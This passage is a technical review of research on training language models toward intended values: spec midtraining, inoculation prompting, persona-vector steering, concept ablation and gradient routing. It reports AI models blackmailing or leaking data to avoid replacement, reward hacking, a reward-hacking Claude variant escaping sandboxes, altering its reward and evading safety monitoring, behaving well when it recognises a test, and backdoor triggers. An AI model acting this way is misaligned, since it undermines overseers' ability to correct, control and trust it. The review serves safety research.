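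$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value after each kind of training. For example, if the score is 0.40 with neither, 0.45 with the cheese data and 0.55 with the documents, simple addition predicts 0.60 with both. A score of 0.70 would leave an extra effect of 0.10.

They reproduced the experiment on six models, as closely as the published data and code allowed. Seven of the twelve combinations of model and value showed a positive extra effect, though one was marginal. The other five showed no extra effect distinguishable from zero. Their Llama model had a clear effect for American culture (0.16) but none for affordability. They trained each model only once per condition, so some of this variation may be chance. The experiment shows that documents can determine what a model learns from identical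 data, but the effect seems less reliable than the original result suggests.

### Results in agentic tests

The main safety experiment used a set of scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent. The model reads emails showing that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for this kind of situation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a single user message, so it included no examples of the email task.

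| Training | Misaligned, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. This version copies only the SFT stage, so the full method might do better. Baines and colleagues confirmed the Qwen2.5 result. Li and colleagues' released checkpoints scored 3 per cent with midtraining and 48 per cent without, and newly trained models scored 6 and 44 per cent.

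Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed to reach a given score, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the factor was 60 when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 when they did. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents. With the largest fine-tuning sets, Qwen3 fine-tuned on demonstrations with written reasoning also came close to zero misalignment without midtraining, so this test can't show whether midtraining still helps a model that has had a lot of reasoning training.

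Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules to test whether models learn more from reasons than from rules. One spec only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third broke them into many subrules, matching the explanations in length. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations were better at preventing one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this error fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with subrules.

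All of these scenarios concern a model protecting itself or its goals. The results say little about flattery, reward hacking or ordinary dishonesty.

### What Anthropic compared and what it used

Anthropic studied this because Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in the same kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In their account, a model given an unfamiliar agentic task fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

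Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant declined to do the harmful thing. This reduced its average misalignment on three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then prompted the model to think about its ethical obligations while it wrote the transcripts, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant made equally good choices in the new transcripts but also explained them, and misalignment fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

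A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had 85 million. In its conversations, a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. As the last step in producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misalignment was 19 per cent, so the quality of the answers accounts for most of the gain.

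The model trained on the advice data also behaved better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the test. Success on a test is weaker evidence of good general behaviour when the training data closely resembles the test.

Training on documents about the constitution also improved behaviour on the test, even though the documents look nothing like it. Combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI character reached its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of them to show good "mental health", but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

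Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Anthropic has applied the newer methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the test, but Anthropic also changed other training data, RL environments and rewards over the same period, so that score doesn't measure what the documents contributed.

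### Contrary examples and missing ones

In the calculation about cheese, the starting odds stay the same only because every demonstration fits both values equally well. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of affordability, one demonstration with a probability of 0.9 under the American value and 0.1 under affordability makes them even. A second such demonstration makes them 9 to 1 in favour of the American value.

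Baines and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter of fairness rules, which favours crews that have had little work, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter favoured, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

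This is less surprising than the small percentage suggests, because the other 98 per cent of the data was consistent with both motives, so every example that distinguished them favoured profit. But Baines and colleagues also tried a mix with equal numbers of examples favouring each motive. By the simple calculation, this mix should leave the odds unchanged, yet it also removed most of the effect of midtraining. Perhaps a dispatcher who sometimes follows one motive and sometimes the other fits such data best.

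Midtraining gave more protection in the email scenarios. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5's misalignment rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model without midtraining. With 20 per cent contradictory examples, it reached 67 per cent, about the level of the original baseline. Developers who use midtraining therefore still have to find and remove contradictory examples.

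Behaviour that no demonstration covers is harder to teach. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the seven charter rules that can decide between crews. On cases decided by the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53 per cent of the time with midtraining and 19 per cent without. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The midtraining documents helped, but not enough for a developer to rely on a rule that only the documents covered.

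Some of the benefit also came from worked examples inside the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, documents with such examples raised charter-following after ambiguous fine-tuning from 22 to 65 per cent, while documents that only described the charter raised it to 37 per cent.

### How much survives later training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how far such effects persist through post-training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the AI-related content of the data. In one version, about 1 per cent of the data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

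Adding the documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent on questions about scenarios like those in the documents, and from 40 to 6 per cent on questions from a safety textbook, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. Filtering out most text about AI reduced the share only to 31 per cent on the first set. After both models had the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

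Adding the documents only in the final 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Without the special prompt, the rate after post-training was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents appeared throughout. This makes the method much easier to try, since developers can apply it to a model they already have. However, the method lowered scores by an average of 2 to 4 points across seven capability benchmarks, and it didn't protect against emergent misalignment.

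Tice and colleagues used no RL and never tested a model on carrying out a task. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then gave it SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning. The documents still improved its answers to the two-option questions, but by a smaller margin. On most tests using realistic chats, however, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored similarly, with scores at least as high as those of a model that had seen neither. On agentic tests, the three models did about equally well on average.

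Tice and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs. The documents made the base model less aligned, but after post-training it was better aligned than the ordinary model. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, so later training can use it. In that case, the model wouldn't be adopting the values the documents describe.

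The OpenAI experiment doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' method, because the experiment included no safety training after the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents and aligned demonstrations worked far better together than either did alone. The OpenAI documents also described what AIs did in particular scenarios, while Li and colleagues' documents explained a spec.

Kutasov and colleagues combined constitution documents with good demonstrations before RL. They then ran RL on several versions of a small Claude model in environments that reward harmlessness, and found that the advantage from the documents and demonstrations lasted throughout. But this RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

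Results in the dispatch world were less favourable. Baines and colleagues used RL to train a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on assignments where fairness and profit favoured the same choice. Without written reasoning, the charter documents increased charter-following by only 8 percentage points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. When it reasoned in writing, it often mentioned the charter, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

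### Telling a changed value from a changed answer

Asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out whether they have changed. Of the two GLM models, one followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent, yet they were equally accurate about its rules and about equally likely to say they put rules before profit. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

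A more informative test requires the model to give something up to act on the value. When Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter favoured, the model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew. The model fine-tuned with 2 per cent contrary examples chose it less often as the price rose. A similar test for the email scenarios could vary how much accepting replacement would set back the agent's goal.

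A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI warns that alignment documents could make this more likely. Documents on the same subject with the opposite message are a useful control. If both sets improve the scores equally, the improvement can't come from the values in the alignment documents.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses synthetic documents to measure whether a model seeks reward. It gives the example of an RL agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The two motives produce the same behavior until someone moves the coin. With a language model, researchers can instead change what the model believes will be rewarded. They could train one copy to believe that graders reward an agent for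 accepting replacement, and another to believe that graders reward it for resisting. If the copies then behave differently, the model was probably giving whatever answer it expected to score well.

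## Inoculation prompting: asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Midtraining on a spec changes what a model associates with the assistant before fine-tuning begins. Inoculation prompting makes a similar change inside the fine-tuning data. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains on the original responses, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two separate papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method mostly on small open models, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The groups had been testing the idea independently and agreed on a shared name when they learned of each other's work.

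Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems with solutions that cheat on the tests. One problem asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, the test expects 10, and the solution just returns 10. Ordinary SFT on this data teaches the model to write Python, but also to cheat. Wichers and colleagues kept such solutions and added an instruction to each prompt. One version began "Your code should only work on the provided test case" and added that the code should fail on everything else. They trained the model with ordinary SFT and then tested it on prompts without the instruction. The method needs no new responses and no labels showing which responses are bad.

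### Explaining the behaviour away

SFT pushes a response up in proportion to the gap between how often it appears in the data and the probability the model already assigns it. The model in the earlier example flatters with probability 0.20. If 65 per cent of the training responses flatter, the average push on flattery under ordinary prompts starts at 0.45, and training continues until the model flatters 65 per cent of the time. But if the prompts include an instruction to flatter that raises the probability to 0.65 before training, the upward pushes from flattering examples and the downward pushes from plain ones cancel on average. Training then has no average effect on how often the model flatters, and without the instruction the probability should return to 0.20.

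Tan and colleagues call this "explaining away". A model trained on insecure code can fit the data by becoming more malicious in general. If the system prompt already describes the assistant as malicious, the insecure code is less surprising, and that general change would do little to improve the fit.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the result. Let $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ be the strength of a trait before and after training, both measured without the instruction. Let $T_{\text{data}}$ be its strength in the training responses, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ its strength in the untrained model when the prompt includes the instruction. If training fits the data fully, then

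$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\big(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}}\big),$$

where $k$ is the change without the instruction divided by the change with it. For the flattery example with $k = 1$, the formula gives:

| Flattery the instruction produces before training | Flattery after training, without the instruction |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (no effect) | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.65 | 0.20 |
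| 0.80 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the instruction produces more flattery than the data contains, so training reduces it. Wichers and colleagues saw this once when testing the formula on GPT-4.1 mini. Across 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait, $k$ was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. Training therefore changed the model about as much without the instruction as with it, and inoculation worked because the instruction left training little to change.

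Inoculation prompting can suppress traits that the developer wants in the same way as unwanted ones. In one test, the training responses were playful and brief. With an instruction to be brief, the model learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In another, the responses were empathetic and playful. An instruction to be playful kept the model from learning playfulness but also empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. A good instruction therefore has to produce the unwanted trait without producing the wanted one.

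Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a model an arbitrary association. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers. When this second stage used a neutral system prompt, the model started to answer in German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. "You are Alice" no longer had this effect when they skipped the initial training. An instruction therefore seems to work because the model already expects the trained behaviour to follow it. The effect was less reliable in a similar experiment with capital letters and Spanish, where "You are Alice" protected less well than an explicit instruction to write in capitals.

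### Results with fixed training data

In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained models on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. GPT-4.1 then answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish too. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered those requests in English, often in capitals, although none of its training answers were in English. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, but the size of the effect depended on the system prompt used in testing. It gave capitalised English answers 75 per cent of the time when instructed to be a helpful and concise assistant and 35 per cent when instructed only to be a helpful one, compared with 2 and 1 per cent without inoculation.

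Developers can also inoculate only part of a dataset. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

To test inoculation against emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". One dataset contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Even these harmless tastes caused some misalignment. The prompt removed nearly all of the misalignment in each case. When the prompt was absent after training, the models still wrote insecure code or expressed the odd tastes, perhaps because the prompt described malice and not these narrower habits.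 On the insecure code, a placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but mentioned no flaw did not protect against misalignment.

Another experiment tested backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure solutions whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose prompts didn't. Adding a system prompt during training that said the assistant was malicious only when it saw "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. Developers who suspect tampering could therefore use this method without knowing the trigger or which examples contain it. A prompt that called the assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

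Preliminary results on subliminal learning are harder to explain. Here a model passes on a preference through data that appears unrelated to it. A copy of GPT-4.1 told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and another copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Training prompts that mentioned owls prevented the rise, even one that expressed hatred of them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect the model was learning to give more weight to the word "owl" than to a liking for the animal. If so, the inoculation depended more on the prompt using that word than on it describing the trait.

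Wichers and colleagues also measured whether models still learned the useful part of the data. They used four kinds of data. The table includes a measure, discussed below, of how well the choice of prompt can be predicted.

| Model | Training responses | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Code that passes only the given test | Cheating on tests | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Maths chats in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
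| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant ratings that are higher when the review mentions ambiance | Rating by ambiance | 0.90 |
| Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | 0.69 |

They also trained the Qwen model only on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it then solved more problems correctly than before training. The cheating examples probably taught it Python syntax and how to follow the request. All four prompts worked better than training on ordinary prompts and adding an instruction to behave well only at test time. Unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing.

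On the restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. In the maths chats, most prompts stating that the user was right reduced false agreement but slightly lowered accuracy on the trained task. Four of the five prompts tried on the Reddit data reduced harassment compared with the test-time baseline.

### Choosing the instruction

The formula predicts that an instruction which draws out more of the unwanted trait before training will protect better against it. The correlations in the table show this relationship in all four rows, across the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried. Developers can therefore test candidate instructions on the model before training it, and train only with those that draw out the trait most strongly.

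This is a useful filter but an unreliable way to choose between strong candidates. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing only the word "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective against false agreement. Instructions to praise the user during training made the model praise people less afterwards, but it still agreed with their mistakes. Developers therefore need to describe the unwanted behaviour precisely, for example by distinguishing agreement from praise.

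The Qwen coding result also doesn't fit the simple version of explaining away. None of the prompts made that model cheat before training, since it had never learned to follow instructions. They still protected it. In Mixtral, showing an example of cheating in the prompt produced no cheating before training but worked well as inoculation. The formula predicts no benefit in either case. Perhaps the models learned to use the instruction early in training, and the instruction then began to account for the cheating. Or they may have learned to cheat, but mainly when the prompt contained the instruction.

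In practice, the developer must know which behaviour to name. They must also be able to measure it to compare prompts, which is hard for subtle traits. In preliminary experiments on the coding and Reddit data, protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues think the longer training might override the model's original understanding of the instruction, and they suggest mixing in general instruction-following data to prevent this. Inoculating data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour caused no significant loss on the main tasks, but the model followed other instructions less well after training on harmless Reddit replies.

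### Why reinforcement learning needs a further assumption

The two papers tested only SFT, where the training responses are fixed. In RL, the reward continues to favour flattery however much the model already flatters. With a reward of 1 for flattery and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.5, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the starting odds. If an instruction has already raised the probability of flattery to 0.65, training raises it to 0.93. If the same multiplication carries over to prompts without the instruction, the probability there rises from 0.20 to 0.65, as it would have without inoculation.

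Inoculation can still help in RL if the model learns to flatter mainly when asked. This is plausible because flattering on request is a form of instruction-following, and the reward might strengthen that instead of a general tendency to flatter. But in the GPT-4.1 mini experiment, training effects carried over almost fully to prompts without the instruction. Although that experiment used SFT and RL may differ, the result is a reason not to assume that the model will learn to flatter mainly when asked.

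A very strong instruction would reduce the effect of the reward in a different way. RL learns by comparing responses that receive different rewards. Without a KL penalty, the push on flattery is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. This is 0.16 at $p = 0.20$, 0.23 at 0.65 and 0.01 at 0.99. So a moderately strong instruction increases the initial push, and only one that almost always produces flattery makes it very small. But the model then rarely tries the behaviour the developer wants it to learn.

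Wichers and colleagues suggest generating responses with ordinary prompts and adding the instruction only when updating the model, so that the instruction doesn't make the model misbehave more while generating its training data. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tried a related method, recontextualisation, in RL. Tan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such prompts can reduce specification gaming, in which a model exploits a badly specified objective.

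### What reward hacking teaches a model

The RL case matters because real training environments contain flaws that a model can exploit. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) as evidence that reward hacking in production training can cause emergent misalignment.

Anthropic later studied the problem by deliberately training a version of Claude on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's statement of 31 August 2026. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape its sandbox (the isolated system in which it ran), attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, altered its own reward function and evaded safety monitoring. Neither the same model before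 this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

ITmedia reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026, reviewed the environments in use, and found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10 per cent of them. In February, it had discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

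Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, and gives a less alarming account of how far its misbehaviour spread. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. But it would do such things when a prompt said its work would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on insecure code led to misbehaviour in ordinary conversation.

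If this account is right, the signs of grading acted much like an inoculation prompt, because the model learned to misbehave mainly when they were present. This gives some support to the assumption behind inoculation in RL that behaviour learned from rewards can remain specific to a context. The choice of context also matters, because a developer can leave an inoculation prompt out of a finished product, but coding agents routinely work with visible tests and scores. The safety of a model like this would depend on whether it treated an ordinary job as a graded task.

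### When the behaviour returns

If an instruction fully explains a trait, training should change the model very little. The model might still misbehave when given the inoculation prompt, as the original model would, but other prompts should be safe. But Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against misalignment from insecure code could become misaligned again when a system prompt merely described the security of the code they wrote.

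They found the same problem with Betley and colleagues' educational data, where the mention of a security course works as inoculation. After training, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under its default system prompt, but it gave some to unrelated questions when the system prompt was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model gave none with that prompt, which contains no request for misconduct, so GPT-4.1 must have learned this response during fine-tuning. Explaining away can therefore account for only part of the effect. Training also seems to make the model associate the trait with features of the training prompts.

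Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern after diluting bad data and call it conditional misalignment. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that Dubiński and colleagues also found it after inoculation, under harmless prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. They also cite Riché and Warncke (2026), who found that a fixed training prompt can make wanted traits depend on the prompt too. A comparison that measures behaviour only without the prompt may therefore overstate how selectively inoculation works, because wanted and unwanted traits both partly disappear when the prompt is removed.

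Inoculation can also make models more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested. A Qwen 2.5 model trained on cheating code cheated more when asked to and also complied more often with other harmful requests, though this comparison used single training runs. Other models showed no change or became less compliant. Tan and colleagues found slightly more harmful compliance in inoculated GPT-4.1 models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They suggest inoculating before safety training, which can then restore refusals. This seems sensible, but unless the safety training also covers prompts that resemble the inoculation data, it could leave the conditional behaviour in place.

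### Adding clean examples under other prompts

When every training example contains the inoculation prompt, the data doesn't determine what the model should do without it. The data is consistent with a model that flatters only when told to, but also with one that flatters whenever a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues address this with stratified inoculation prompting. They assume that most examples contain both a wanted and an unwanted trait, so filtering would discard too much. They also assume that the developer can identify a few clean examples with only the wanted trait.

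All the mixed examples get the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones get a variety of other prompts, some neutral or unrelated to the trait and some telling the model to avoid it. In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5 per cent of the dataset, but each appeared about five times as often as usual, so they filled 25 per cent of the training positions. The model therefore sees the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one in many contexts, which inoculation prompting alone can't provide.

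Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on six combinations of model and traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One Qwen model learned to answer in French from examples that were also in capital letters. Llama 3.1 70B learned to give conditional advice, of the form "if this happens, do that", from medical answers that were also dangerous. When prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation in all six cases, including under kinds of prompt that the training hadn't used. The models also retained more of the wanted trait on average, and emergent misalignment was lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice.

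The stratified method's benefit comes partly from repeating the clean examples and partly from the prompts paired with them. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same clean examples just as often but with the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified method. The clean examples also need to show the wanted trait. When they were neutral answers in the French experiment, the model avoided capitals but hardly learned to answer in French.

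A mixed example placed under an ordinary prompt teaches the model to misbehave without being asked. When the researchers introduced such sorting errors, the unwanted trait returned substantially, whereas giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm. Developers should therefore use ordinary prompts only for examples they are confident are clean, even if few remain. Repeating these clean examples reduced the unwanted behaviour even when they made up only 1 per cent of the dataset.

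Deliberately misclassifying clean examples can even be useful. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the mixed responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the prompt drew out the unwanted trait less, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also trained models to show the trait mainly when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password, which a company could remove from users' requests before they reached the model. Neither measure makes the behaviour impossible to elicit, and the researchers did not search systematically for prompts that would bring it back.

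The experiments also made sorting easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had written a clean and a mixed response to every request. They tested random sorting errors, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest examples of a trait. The experiments did not include data with several unwanted traits at once. A model trained entirely on clean examples still showed less of the unwanted trait across the full range of prompts than one trained with the stratified method, so clean data is the safer choice where enough of it is available.

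## Steering or editing internal representations during training

Inoculation prompting needs an instruction that makes the model show the unwanted trait before training. Such an instruction can be hard to find, because a safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech on request and a base model may ignore the instruction. Developers who control the training code can instead change the network's activations, gradients or weights, and undo the intervention when training ends.

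### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering, which uses a persona vector for the unwanted trait, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to compute one for "evil". The model answers a set of questions under a system prompt that asks for an evil assistant, and again under one that asks for a helpful assistant. A judge model discards the answers where the prompt didn't work. For each remaining question $i$, let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the average activations at one layer over the evil and the helpful answer. The persona vector is the difference of their means:

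$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^-$$

If the evil answers average $(4,5)$ and the helpful ones $(1,1)$, then $v = (3,4)$.

During fine-tuning, preventative steering replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $v = (3,4)$, the activation $(2,1)$ becomes $(3.5,3)$. The backward pass needs no change, because the added term is constant and has zero derivative with respect to $h$. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

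Adding a trait's vector $v$ to the activations during training can keep the model from learning the trait. To see why, consider only how far the activations point along $v$. Suppose this coordinate starts at 1 and the training data fits best when it is 3. If steering contributes $s$ and the weights contribute $w$, training adjusts $w$ until $w + s = 3$. With $s = 2$, $w$ stays at 1, so the coordinate is still 1 when the vector is removed after training.

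| Steering during training ($s$) | Coordinate at use ($w$) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |
| +2 | 1 |
| +3 | 0 |

Suppose that fitting the training data requires shifting the model's activations by 2 along a direction $v$. If we add 2 along $v$ during training, the weights don't need to change, much as they don't need to learn a trait that an inoculation prompt already accounts for. If we subtract 2 instead, the weights learn a shift of 4 to compensate, and the activations overshoot by 2 once the subtraction stops. Both results assume that training fits the data fully and can do so only by moving along $v$.

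In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested subtracting the persona vector during training. They trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and asked it Betley and colleagues' questions. Without steering, 24.2 per cent of answers were misaligned. Subtracting the vector raised the rate to 49.7 per cent, while random vectors of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. These results cover three training seeds. Nadaf cites an earlier version with one seed per condition, where the rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent, so the effect held in a small replication.

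### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes a direction from the activations. Let $\hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert$ be the vector scaled to length 1. The projection is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

For $v = (3,4)$, the unit vector $\hat v$ is $(0.6,0.8)$. Its dot product with the activation $(2,1)$ is 2, so the projection subtracts $2\hat v = (1.2,1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, computing $h' = h - VV^\top h$ deletes all of their directions at once.

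The developer first has to find the directions to delete. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues used SAEs and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Nadaf notes that these directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one, so the developer needs to have completed a bad run already. During the real run, a projection deletes the directions from the activations in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the same projection, so earlier layers get no signal to move their output along the deleted directions. The developer removes the projection at the end of training.

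Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt got a smaller reduction by deleting a single persona direction in the general Qwen model of the same size. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when they deleted a random direction instead. The model still learned to write insecure code nearly as often as it did with the random direction deleted. They ran each condition only once.

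Nadaf's projection seems to work only when applied to the activations, where it prevented all misalignment. When he removed the same directions from the weight gradients instead, the misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent, against 26.7 per cent without any intervention, though the two experiments aren't strictly comparable because the gradient version trained fewer weight matrices. Penalties that discourage a trait without deleting it have also worked poorly. Nadaf cites a failed attempt by Chen and colleagues, in which the model learned to represent the trait along other directions, and one by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in which misalignment returned during the second pass through the data. His own projection still prevented misalignment after a second pass.

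I think Drake and Eberstadt overgeneralize when they conclude from their steering result that removing a persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. They subtracted a fixed vector, which training can offset by changing the weights, whereas a projection sets the coordinate along that direction to zero regardless of the weights. Nadaf also trained on openly harmful advice, and his projection worked, though it interfered with learning the training task.

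### Gradient routing

Steering and ablation both require a direction for the trait, but gradient routing requires only labels on some of the training examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose a part of the network to hold the unwanted behaviour and restrict labelled examples to updating that part. For an activation $a$ and a mask $m$ of 0 or 1, they compute

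$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}$ passes on the value but blocks the gradient. The forward pass is therefore the same for either value of $m$, and only the backward pass differs. After training, they delete the chosen part.

Discarding the labelled examples before training is hard to beat when labels are complete, but they rarely are. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees, and tried to remove its ability to model those stories. They added extra neurons, routed words from the labelled forest stories to them, then deleted the neurons and briefly fine-tuned the rest of the model on other stories. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this removed more of the ability than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones. It also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion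 to how much data was routed.

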